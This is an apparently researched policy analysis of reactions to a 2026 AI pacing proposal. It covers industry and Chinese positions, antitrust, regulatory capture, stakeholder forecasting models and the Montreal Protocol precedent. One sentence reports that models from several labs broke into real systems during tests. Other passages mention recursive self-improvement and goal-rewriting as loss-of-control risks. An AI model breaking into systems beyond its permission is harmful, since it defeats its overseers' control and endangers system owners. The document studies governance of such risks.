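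Zuckerberg supported the independent evaluators in Amodei's plan, calling them "industry best practice" and asking for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). But he objected to letting other companies influence Meta's pace, which fits the company's record of joining the Seoul commitments and refusing the EU code.

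He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called such racing one of the riskiest routes to losing control, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Two researchers at the Institute for Progress favour a similar form of pacing. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes giving companies that cross a danger threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Meta might accept such a rule because it says it already behaves that way. The rule would probably be harder on Anthropic and OpenAI, which could complain that Meta was shaping it to suit itself.

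Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Dreamforce conference, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026) reports that he called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice" and advised companies to run as fast as they could, but to pause if a product seemed unsafe or the company out of control. Nvidia's opposition is unsurprising, because it earns more when developers build more data centres. Its position still matters to anyone drafting an agreement, because a limit on computing power would be much easier to enforce with the chip seller's help.

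### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Open-weight developers had organised before Amodei's essay appeared. On 24 July, 25 companies led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. More than 270 had signed within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Two days before the letter, a group representing 179 start-ups had told the White House that the start-ups depended on cheap foreign open-weight models.

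Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that these measures favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. It adds that Nvidia, on the other side, also has an interest, because it sells more chips when there are many small developers than when there are a few closed laboratories.

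OpenAI, Google and xAI eventually signed the open-weights letter, and two months later their leaders praised Amodei's essay. A drafter therefore shouldn't treat the industry as two fixed camps. A company may support a slowdown at the frontier and oppose limits on publishing weights, and a proposal that combines these measures will face opposition from those who object to either one.

Chinese developers have given little sign of wanting to slow down. They released 16 models in one month, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. The release schedule is better evidence, since one engineer does not speak for the company. But these companies were not breaking any agreement, and nobody had offered them one under which American firms would slow down too.

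*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports more specific views from senior Chinese researchers at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "Development is paramount" and would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Neither man runs a commercial developer, but Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI, so a narrow rule on such systems might meet less resistance in China than a general slowdown.

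### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an established company or industry shapes rules to serve itself, often by shutting out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and The New Indian Express applies his theory to the pacing essay. The full charge against Anthropic and OpenAI has four steps:

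1. Safety rules would cost their competitors more than them.
2. They would influence who writes and enforces the rules.
3. They want the rules for those reasons, and not for safety.
4. Governments should therefore reject the rules.

The claim about costs is correct for a flat audit fee but not for a rule that exempts small firms. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Critics answered that a regulator could later change the thresholds. Congress could address that objection by writing the thresholds into the law, but this would make them harder to update. Small firms' costs also don't explain the opposition of Meta, which planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026.

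Critics have better evidence when they question evaluators' independence from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and Amodei's leading example of an embedded evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Amodei's safeguard is to let evaluators publish their findings, apart from sensitive details, without Anthropic's approval. This keeps Anthropic from blocking those findings but does not reassure a competitor that METR would inspect. The wider range of evaluators that Zuckerberg requested would reassure competitors more, especially if a company could object to a particular evaluator.

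Motives are harder to establish. The Fudan centre suspected Anthropic of courting investors before its share sale, and OpenAI was planning a sale too. But the rules that the two companies propose would also bind them, and the evaluators could publish embarrassing findings just before a sale. Outsiders can't settle the question, but they can still judge the danger. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which opposes a slowdown, have all broken into real systems during tests.

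Even if the first three claims were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a rule can protect established companies and reduce a danger at the same time. A government would need to compare the gain in safety with the loss of competition, and look for a version of the rule that harmed competition less. In the invented audit example, sharing the cost by revenue pays for the same audits without ruining the small firm. If a large company rejected that change and could not give a safety reason, its critics would have good evidence of capture.

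### How antitrust law turns willing companies into refusers

American antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself but generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people whose business they harm can sue for three times their losses. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to delay better models could face the same problem, though a shared testing standard would be easier to defend.

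Suppose a company would gladly slow down if its two main rivals did the same. Its lawyers may advise it not to ask them for a promise because of antitrust law. Without that promise, it expects to lose customers and researchers if it slows down, so it continues at full speed and declines to join any pact. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that never wanted to slow down. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption to address this problem.

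Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed one. Yet in the same post he wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law makes such an agreement between two competitors risky, and a presidential adviser's encouragement would not stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing.

Developers can also use antitrust law as an excuse to reject limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies that met to discuss safety could indeed end up discussing prices. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it uses the legal routes that already exist. The Justice Department will review a planned agreement and say whether it currently intends to challenge it. A company that wanted to coordinate would have reason to ask, although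 the answer would not block private lawsuits.

The law also lets competitors lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all, even if it would hurt other firms. Companies that want a slowdown therefore have a legal reason to campaign for regulation instead of making a private agreement. Critics then cite the campaign as evidence of regulatory capture.

### How a company's refusal becomes its government's position

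American executives made the case against a slowdown to Washington before and during the September dispute. In early August, Zuckerberg wrote that delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage US leadership and help foreign models. On 14 September, the day Trump denounced the pacing campaign, he phoned Huang during a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put the call on loudspeaker. Trump repeated his case against a slowdown, and Huang agreed, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*.

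Trump may have held that view already, so neither episode proves that the companies changed his mind. The White House Accord is better evidence of their influence. Technology leaders adopted it at a lunch on 29 September, promising internal controls and voluntary outside audits, according to Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all accepted outside evaluators by then. The accord left out the coordinated slowdown that Meta and Nvidia opposed. The government's position matched what the companies could agree on, but that would also be expected if the government wanted a voluntary pledge that everyone would sign.

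In China, the influence may instead run from the government to companies, since the government has more power over them. Advisers such as Gao Wen, who runs a laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, connect the two. An American dispute about competition also became part of the Chinese case against the proposal within a week, when Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American executives of trying to keep their market dominance and quoted Sacks in support.

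Companies can also make it easier for a government to accept limits. American chemical manufacturers did this when they helped design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and then supported its ratification. A drafter who wants American consent should therefore find out which terms Meta and Nvidia would accept before publishing a proposal, because both companies will be asked about it the same day.

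## Forecasting who will reject a proposal

Stakeholder analysis is a method of predicting a decision by listing the parties and estimating what each one wants, how much power it has and how much it cares. A drafter can apply it to a safety proposal before publishing it:

1. List the parties that could affect the outcome.
2. Find the veto holders.
3. Score every party's position, power and concern, using its votes, statements and spending.
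4. Estimate each veto holder's acceptance limit, the worst terms it would still prefer to having no agreement.
5. Compare the proposal with each limit.

A veto holder will probably reject a proposal that goes beyond its own limit. The scores for position, power and concern help estimate what outcome talks would reach if the parties held them.

### Who counts

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed three criteria for predicting which groups a company's managers will take seriously. A group has power if it can make others do what they otherwise would not. It has legitimacy if others accept its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is pressing and matters a great deal to the group. Managers respond first to groups with all three attributes and often overlook those with only one.

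The 1,178 laboratory employees who asked Washington to support pacing had a legitimate and urgent claim but little power. Mitchell and his colleagues called such groups "dependent" because they need a powerful ally to take up their cause. A forecaster who listed only legitimate parties would miss chip smugglers, who would not be invited to talks but could undermine a ceiling on computing power.

A party's urgency depends on the proposal. Nvidia would have little reason to fight a plan for sharing incident reports, but it would fight a cap on the number of chips in a data centre.

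These criteria predict which parties get attention, but a party that gets attention may be unable to block an agreement. A drafter can find the veto holders by asking, for each party, whether the regime would still work if that party refused and all the others complied. Drawing mostly on evidence from non-binding agreements, Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that companies and campaign groups take part in many international forums on AI, but states still set the agenda, decide the text and choose how to carry it out. A company's refusal therefore matters mainly when its government adopts its position, or when the regime needs something that only the company can provide, such as access to its models.

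### Leaders who must satisfy people at home

A government's acceptance limit also depends on domestic groups. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader has to satisfy both the foreign partner and enough groups at home. He called the set of agreements that could win enough domestic support a "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

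The forecaster therefore needs to know what the groups a leader depends on will accept. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always block one. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it. Chinese leaders face no such vote, though they still need ministries, the armed forces and local officials to carry out what they sign.

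Putnam pointed out that a small win-set can be an advantage in bargaining. A negotiator who says the Senate would never agree may get a better offer, so officials have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home. A foreign deal can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam argued that officials in each government already wanted what their country had promised and used the summit to get it past their opponents. American officials who want compulsory testing of AI models might use an agreement with China in the same way.

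Chinese officials had no reason to reveal their own limits in reply to Amodei's pacing plan, because he couldn't commit Washington to anything.

### Turning evidence into scores

The drafter has to define a scale of strictness before scoring positions. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0 could stand for no shared rules, 10 for a statement of principles, 20 for an incident channel, 30 for shared testing standards, 60 for pacing with inspections and 100 for a halt to superintelligence research.

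*Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) used scales of this kind to forecast the Paris climate agreement of December 2015. The researchers divided the negotiations into 13 issues and scored 16 countries and blocs on each. They based the position scores on 185 documents, interviews with negotiators and their own knowledge of the talks. They judged a party's concern partly by how often and how strongly it had raised an issue. Negotiators provided one set of power scores and some of the researchers provided another, and the two sets were very similar. A drafter can make the same check by asking two people to score the parties separately.

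Statements are the easiest evidence to find but also the easiest to fake, since a government may open with an extreme demand that it expects to drop. Votes are harder to disown, but a government may vote against a proposal for reasons other than how strict it is. The United States, for example, voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI over the UN's role. Spending is better evidence of what a state or developer cares about. Meta spends so much on computing that a ceiling on training would matter to it, whatever its executives said in public.

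Some parties have no clear position to score, as was the case for Brazil and China on the Paris goals for 2050 and 2100. Entering 50 for such a party would assign it a moderate view that it may not hold. It is safer to leave the party out and then test whether a high or low score would change the result.

A party's acceptance limit probably lies between the strictest text it has accepted and the mildest one it has refused. China accepted the statement on military AI at The Hague but not the one at Seoul, which suggests that its limit for such texts lay between them. The United States accepted both and then declined the one at A Coruña. But the presidency passed from Biden to Trump between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, so the American limit may have moved as well.

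If there is no record, the drafter can first estimate the strictest rules a party would accept from the rules it prefers. Suppose strictness is measured on a scale where no agreement is 0, and the party dislikes rules that are too strict as much as rules that are equally too lax. A party that prefers 20 would then accept anything up to 40, because 40 is as far from 20 as 0 is. Its real limit is probably lower if it expects its rival to cheat, because the stricter the rules are, the more it loses by following them when its rival doesn't.

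### A scored example

The numbers in this example are invented. Weight is power multiplied by concern, because a powerful party that doesn't care about an issue will not use its power.

| Party | Position | Power | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 20 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Chinese government | 25 | 70 | 60 | 4,200 |
| Developers for pacing | 60 | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| Developers against | 10 | 35 | 80 | 2,800 |
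| US allies | 55 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 |

The weighted mean is the sum of each position times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights:

483,750 / 16,950 ≈ 28.5.

The weighted median is the position at which the parties' weights, added from the laxest party to the strictest, pass half of their 16,950 total, or 8,475. The developers against pacing contribute 2,800, and adding the US government raises the total to 8,800, so the median is the American position, 20.

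The median suits a decision by majority, since no coalition with more than half the weight would prefer something else. The mean suits bargaining in which everyone gets some concession. It is the point *p* that minimises Σ *w*(*p* − *x*)², the weighted sum of squared distances from each party's position *x*, where *w* is the party's weight. Neither calculation allows for a veto, so the acceptance limits are also needed.

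Suppose Washington would accept at most 35 on this scale and Beijing at most 30. Both would reject a proposal at 60, but talks could still settle near 28, which is slightly weaker than shared testing standards.

The forecast of a settlement is fragile. Each row of the next table changes one score and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 20 |
| US position 25 instead of 20 | 30.3 | 25 |
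| Power of developers for pacing 40 instead of 30 | 30.1 | 25 |
| Position of developers for pacing 80 instead of 60 | 31.7 | 20 |
| Chinese concern 70 instead of 60 | 28.4 | 25 |
| Power of developers against 70 instead of 35 | 25.9 | 20 |

Three of the five changes push the mean above Beijing's limit of 30. Few analysts could say with confidence whether the American position is 20 or 25. The change from 60 to 80 could result from the drafter placing pacing further up the scale, without any difference of opinion.

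The forecast for the original proposal is much more robust, because it depends only on the limits, which none of these changes affects. For both governments to accept a proposal at 60, Beijing's limit would have to be twice its estimate and Washington's 25 points above its estimate.

The limits are estimates too. Suppose Beijing's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40, and Washington's anywhere from 25 to 45. Beijing then has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a proposal at 28, and Washington an 85 per cent chance. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the chance that both accept is 51 per cent, although 28 is below both best guesses. It could be as high as 60 per cent if the drafter has misjudged both governments in the same direction. The chance that both accept a proposal at 60 is still zero.

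### Models that simulate the bargaining

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has built forecasting models on positions, power and concern since the 1980s. His models also simulate how the parties might change one another's positions. In the version used for Paris, which he calls the Predictioneer's Game, every pair of parties plays a short game:

1. One party may ask the other to shift its position.
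2. The other accepts or makes a counter-proposal.
3. The first party offers a compromise or applies pressure.
4. If it offers a compromise, the other negotiates or applies pressure of its own.
5. A party under pressure retaliates or gives in.

Each party is initially unsure whether the others prefer to bargain or to coerce, and whether they would retaliate, and it revises its beliefs as it sees what they do. Because either member of a pair can move first, the five parties in the invented example would play 20 such games in every round. The simulation ends when the average party expects to be worse off in the next round, or when a veto holder decides it is better to stop. The veto rule makes the simulation more suitable than a weighted mean when one government can walk away.

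The Paris team also used the Exchange Model, developed by the sociologist Frans Stokman and colleagues, in which parties trade support across issues. For example, Beijing might accept more inspection if Washington eased its chip limits and each cared more about what it received than what it gave up. The team ran one version that allowed trades among all 13 issues and another that allowed them only among related issues, such as those about money. The narrower version was more accurate, though the difference could have been due to chance. Sprinz and colleagues suggest that trades between topics are harder because different groups of officials, often from different ministries, negotiate them. A trade of chips for inspection could face the same obstacle in Washington, where the Commerce Department runs the chip controls and the treasury secretary has spoken for the AI dialogue.

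### How accurate the forecasts have been

*Predicting Paris* is a useful test because the researchers published their forecasts before the conference. They also surveyed 38 climate experts more than two months before it began. The table shows each method's average distance from the outcome across the 13 issues. The study did not include the row for a constant guess of 50, which is calculated from the same outcomes.

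| Method | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 |
| Exchange Model, related issues only | 18.6 |
| Guessing 50 on every issue | 18.8 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 |
| A typical individual expert | 20.8 |
| Exchange Model, all issues | 24.4 |

The models did about as well as guessing the middle of every scale. The experts' average forecast did better, although its advantage over the models was not statistically significant. It also beat the typical expert on all 13 issues, partly because the error of an average can never exceed the average error. For example, if two experts guess 0 and 100 and the outcome is 50, each is wrong by 50 but their average is exactly right. The size of the improvement, almost six points, is more informative. A drafter can easily get a similar benefit by asking several people for separate estimates.

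The experts' average forecast was sometimes badly wrong. It was 33 for the 2100 emissions goal, while the models gave between 85 and 91 and the outcome was 80. The experts were closer than the models on the volume of climate finance, where they forecast 17, the models ranged from 41 to 60, and the outcome was 20. Slides that the team presented on 18 November 2015, also titled *Predicting Paris* (2015), show that the experts' forecasts had almost no correlation with either model's. A drafter can use such disagreements to identify which issues need more research, though not to determine which forecast is right.

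The outcome was also hard to score. The researchers asked 12 other experts to score the finished agreement, and the six who replied were more than 20 points apart on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers then scored it themselves. With the outcome this uncertain, a gap of four or five points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. The comparison also uses slightly revised inputs, so the errors are not exactly those of the published forecasts.

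Paris ended in an agreement, so it can't show whether these methods can predict a rejection. The failed Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 is a better test. According to Sprinz and colleagues, Stokman's model correctly identified two issues that would block a comprehensive treaty: whether it would extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make verifiable emissions cuts. Bueno de Mesquita also predicted failure. Both men co-wrote the study, and one conference is a small sample, but drafters need forecasts like Stokman's that identify which clause will cause a refusal.

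The largest comparison of such models is *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book by Robert Thomson and colleagues that covers 66 proposed European laws on matters such as health warnings on tobacco. In its closing chapter, *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report that the mean weighted by power and concern predicted best. Bueno de Mesquita's model of threats and challenges did much worse, only slightly better than models based on formal voting rules. It had done at least as well as its rivals in a smaller test in 1994, a result the chapter attributes to luck.

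It is risky to apply this result to Washington and Beijing because EU governments bargain with one another constantly and prefer to decide by consensus. They therefore seldom use threats, and they often make concessions that they expect others to return later. The United States and China have no such habit. Theory gives another reason for caution. Christopher Achen, one of the book's editors, showed that the weighted mean approximates the result of cooperative bargaining, but only when failure would be very bad for everyone. Early rejections don't meet that condition, because at least one party is content to have no agreement.

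A bigger problem is that the book's data exclude proposals that were withdrawn or still undecided, which are the ones relevant to a drafter. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made European decisions look more consensual than they are.

Bueno de Mesquita later reported better results in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), where his newer model beat its competitors in most tests on EU data. But he was testing his own model, and the Paris forecasts four years later didn't show a clear advantage for it.

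### The CIA's 90 per cent

The best-known claim for these models comes from Stanley Feder, a former analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Bueno de Mesquita (2011) recounts in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* that Feder tested one of the models more than 1,200 times at the agency and found it accurate 90 per cent of the time. An article on the website of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, quotes Feder as saying that the agency made the forecasts before the events, on "scores of issues". If the 1,200 tests covered only scores of issues, many probably concerned the same issue, and their forecasts would tend to be right or wrong together.

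A success rate means little unless you know how hard the questions were. If governments keep their policy nine times out of ten, a forecaster who always predicts no change will also be right 90 per cent of the time. Feder made a more useful comparison when he said that the models hit "the bull's eye" twice as often as the CIA analysts who had supplied the scores. This suggests that the analysts knew more than their forecasts showed, and that writing down positions, power and concern helped make use of that knowledge.

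Outsiders have had trouble checking these claims. Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, objected that Bueno de Mesquita made most of his forecasts in secret for companies and governments, so nobody could tell how often he was right. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita’s Group Decision Model*, found no clear account of the model in the open literature, so they reconstructed it from scattered publications. In Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson praised Bueno de Mesquita for publishing some predictions but argued that a record in journals is no substitute for an open competition in which forecasters who use no grand theory could try to match the model.

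The public evidence gives drafters little reason to buy a simulation. A weighted mean did better than the more elaborate models in the largest test, and takes ten minutes to calculate in a spreadsheet.

### How *A Narrow Path* might fare in China

Scores can indicate that China will probably reject a plan, but not which parts would cause trouble. Red-teaming, in which someone tries to make a plan fail on paper, can identify those parts. One such study, written for a policy sprint run by Apart Research, examined *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI. The plan would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators would license developers according to the computing power they use, and could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals or dissolve a company and auction its assets.

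The study tested four assumptions in the plan against Chinese experience in other industries:

- The regulators would have "adequate independence from political decision-making". In China they answer to the Communist Party. When the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020, they acted after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation.
- Local officials would enforce the rules. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province might protect a successful AI laboratory in the same way.
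- Companies would police themselves. A laboratory could train several models below the licensing threshold on smuggled chips, pass an audit and then merge them into a stronger one.
- The national leadership would keep its word. China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets, but less once it can make enough advanced chips itself.

These are mostly predictions about whether China would comply with the treaty, and a government could refuse to sign for different reasons. But each suggests who might object. Beijing would probably resist a regulator outside the Party's control. American critics would point to local cover-ups as evidence that China would cheat. Even if the drafters fixed all four problems, the moratorium alone would keep the plan near the top of the strictness scale, well past the invented limits at which both governments would reject it.

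Some of the cases suggest that China could comply. The authorities stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. A leadership that wanted a treaty to work could presumably stop a training run just as fast. Beijing's inspectors also eventually changed how Hebei and Shandong behaved. The study offers civil nuclear power as a better precedent, since international inspectors there work alongside Chinese agencies that report to Party-led ministries. Requiring competence and openness instead of independence would remove an objection that Beijing could raise just from reading the text.

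The study relies on analogies and includes no interviews with the Chinese officials who would decide. Its writer also thinks that the United States and its leading laboratories may be a bigger obstacle than China, but a red team looking only at China can't test that. A red team looking at the United States would ask whether 67 senators would vote for a 20-year moratorium and whether the next president would keep it.

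The writer warns that telling Chinese officials they are unwilling to comply could itself wreck the talks. Bueno de Mesquita uses the example of a terrorist group deciding whether to approach a government to show how expecting a refusal can prevent negotiation. The group values a negotiated deal at 100, being rebuffed at 0 and another attack at 40. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government will bargain, an approach is worth 50, so it makes one. If the government declares that it never negotiates and the group lowers its estimate to 30 per cent, an approach is worth only 30, so the group attacks instead. A forecast that Beijing will refuse could likewise lead Washington not to ask, and nobody would find out whether the forecast was right. It is safer to keep such a forecast private and use it to revise the draft.

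### What a forecaster could have known on 11 September 2026

On the day before Amodei published his pacing essay, a forecaster who had seen a draft could have used these facts:

| Date | Fact | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Chinese officials turned the Geneva talks to chip limits | Beijing would object to chip restrictions in a safety plan |
| November 2024 | Both governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command | A narrow agreement was possible |
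| September 2025 | The White House science adviser rejected central international control of AI | Washington would resist a powerful global body |
| January 2026 | A US chip rule cited American technological superiority | Beijing would see further controls as containment |
| May 2026 | An analyst in Washington saw almost no support there for formal talks | Washington might refuse even to talk |
| June 2026 | Fudan University's AI centre questioned Anthropic's motives for proposing a pause | Chinese readers would distrust the messenger |
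| August 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg wrote that a month's delay could damage US leadership | A major American developer would oppose a slowdown |
| Early September 2026 | Trump expected formal AI talks that month, and Beijing said it was willing | Both governments might still talk |
| 8 September 2026 | Three US agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models | Beijing would be on the defensive that week |

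There was strong reason to predict that China would refuse, because the draft combined chip restrictions with a request for cooperation. The case for an American refusal was weaker. Washington had rejected control by international bodies, but Amodei proposed only outside evaluators inside companies as a first step. The facts from early September also suggested that both governments would keep talking whatever they thought of the plan.

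The replies to the essay, the announcement of a dialogue and the White House accord came later, so they can't count towards the forecast.

People who know how a story ended tend to think they would have predicted it, so leaving out later facts isn't enough. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. He told some of them an outcome, and they rated it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Anyone who reads the table today will probably think the rejection was easier to predict than it was.

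One safeguard is to check whether the facts that seem to explain a refusal were also present before an acceptance. American chip limits were already in force in November 2024, when Washington and Beijing reached their agreement on nuclear command, so the limits alone don't predict a refusal. They are a better predictor when the proposal itself includes terms on chips.

Another approach is to start from how often the two governments have accepted comparable texts. Between 2023 and 11 September 2026 there were at least seven: the three military declarations at The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, the agreement on nuclear command, the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations, and the UN resolution on a scientific panel. Both governments accepted three of them: the Hague declaration, the New Delhi declaration and the nuclear command agreement. None of the seven limited how fast either country could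 improve its models, so estimates of the chance that both would accept a pacing plan should start well below three in seven.

Even that count is probably too favourable, because it includes only proposals that someone put forward, and officials tend to drop ideas they expect a rival to refuse. Bueno de Mesquita describes a similar distortion in research on alliances, where the most reliable alliances deter attacks and so never appear in the data on whether allies fought.

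The best protection is to write the forecast down before publishing the proposal. The question should be narrow enough that a stranger could settle it, such as whether a Chinese government spokesman will publicly oppose the chip clauses within seven days. If the question is whether China will "reject" the plan, people may disagree about the answer afterwards, because the foreign ministry may criticise the plan's tone without mentioning its terms.

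The forecaster can then score the forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the refusal comes and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. A single score proves little, but a record of 20 or 30 proposals, including those that were accepted, will give drafters better evidence about their own judgment than anyone has published about forecasts of AI agreements.

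## Writing terms that a rival can accept

When a forecast shows that a veto holder will refuse a proposal, the drafter can change the terms and redo the forecast. A change that improves the terms for one party usually makes them worse for another, so the drafter has to check every veto holder again after each change, including those that had already accepted.

### Giving the rival a larger share

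In the invented freeze example, the rival got 20 of a prize worth 100 and refused if it estimated the risk of racing at less than about 12.3 per cent. Suppose the drafter raises the rival's share to 28.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Race, 20% risk | 36 | 4 |
| Freeze, split 80 to 20 | 71 | 14 |
| Freeze, split 72 to 28 | 0.95 × 72 − 0.05 × 100 = 63.4 | 0.95 × 28 − 0.05 × 100 = 21.6 |

The rival is now indifferent between racing and freezing when

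30 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r* = 21.6,

which gives *r* = 8.4/130, or about 6.5 per cent. A rival that puts the risk at 10 per cent would have refused the first offer but accepts this one. It also has less reason to mind the leader's gain. In Grieco's formula it now refuses only if *k*, its dislike of being behind, is above about 1.8 instead of 0.4.

The leader still gets 63.4, against 36 in a race. Under the old split it would have signed even if it thought racing was perfectly safe. Now it expects 70 from a perfectly safe race, so it signs only if it puts the race risk above about 3.9 per cent. That threshold assumes the leader accepts the 5 per cent estimate of the risk under a freeze. If it instead thinks a freeze removes three quarters of whatever risk racing carries, it signs at any level of risk, because its share of 72 is more than its 70 per cent chance of winning. On that assumption,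 a drafter can offer the rival a share of up to 30 without losing a leader that sees no danger.

In a real agreement, the extra 8 points would have to take the form of chips, chipmaking tools, access to the leader's models or a guaranteed market, and the rival would have to believe that they will arrive. If the rival sees only an even chance that the leader will keep its promise, its expected share is 24 and it refuses below about 9.4 per cent. This doubt halves the expected gain from 8 points to 4, even if the leader fully intends to keep the promise.

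### How China and India came to join the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for persuading countries that rejected an agreement to join by improving its terms. In September 1987 its first signatories agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, stayed out. Both used very little CFC per person, but they expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. A few Western companies controlled the substitutes, so joining would have meant paying those companies to fix a problem that industrial countries had caused nearly all of.

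The 1987 text already contained easier terms for poorer countries. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay the cuts by ten years. India and China qualified but still refused to join. The grace period postponed the cost of switching without reducing it, and a country that built CFC factories in the meantime would later have to replace them.

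In June 1990, the parties met in London and agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. They also created a fund to help developing countries comply. It would hold up to $240 million over three years, a quarter of it from the United States (Los Angeles Times, 1990), or about $20 million a year. The fund began at $160 million, and the parties would add up to $80 million if China and India joined.

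At the parties' meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join the Montreal Protocol, and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India followed in June 1992. The London changes took effect on 10 August that year, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

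The London text also protected developing countries if the money did not arrive. It acknowledged that their compliance would depend on receiving finance and technology. A country that had taken all practicable steps and still fell short for lack of help could notify the other parties, who would then meet to decide what to do. No one could start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met. Any decision about the fund that went to a vote needed majorities among both the developing countries and the donors.

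It is harder to say how much of the change was due to the fund. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls it pivotal to ratification by developing countries. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the guidelines on sharing technology. But members also restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, and the London changes tightened those rules, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The trade rules were therefore making it more expensive to stay out while the fund lowered the cost of joining. The evidence of damage to the ozone layer had also grown worse since 1987. Still, the sequence shows that a delay alone did not win over India or China.

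India's later experience shows the risk of accepting a promise of compensation. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India had expected about $2 billion for its phase-out and had received just over $10 million. By then, industrial countries were also backing a proposal to stop India exporting the gases to other developing countries. A later count in Down To Earth put India's receipts at about $40 million, second only to China's. A Chinese negotiator who knows this history will want fixed delivery dates for chips or tools, and the right to suspend China's own duties if a delivery is late.

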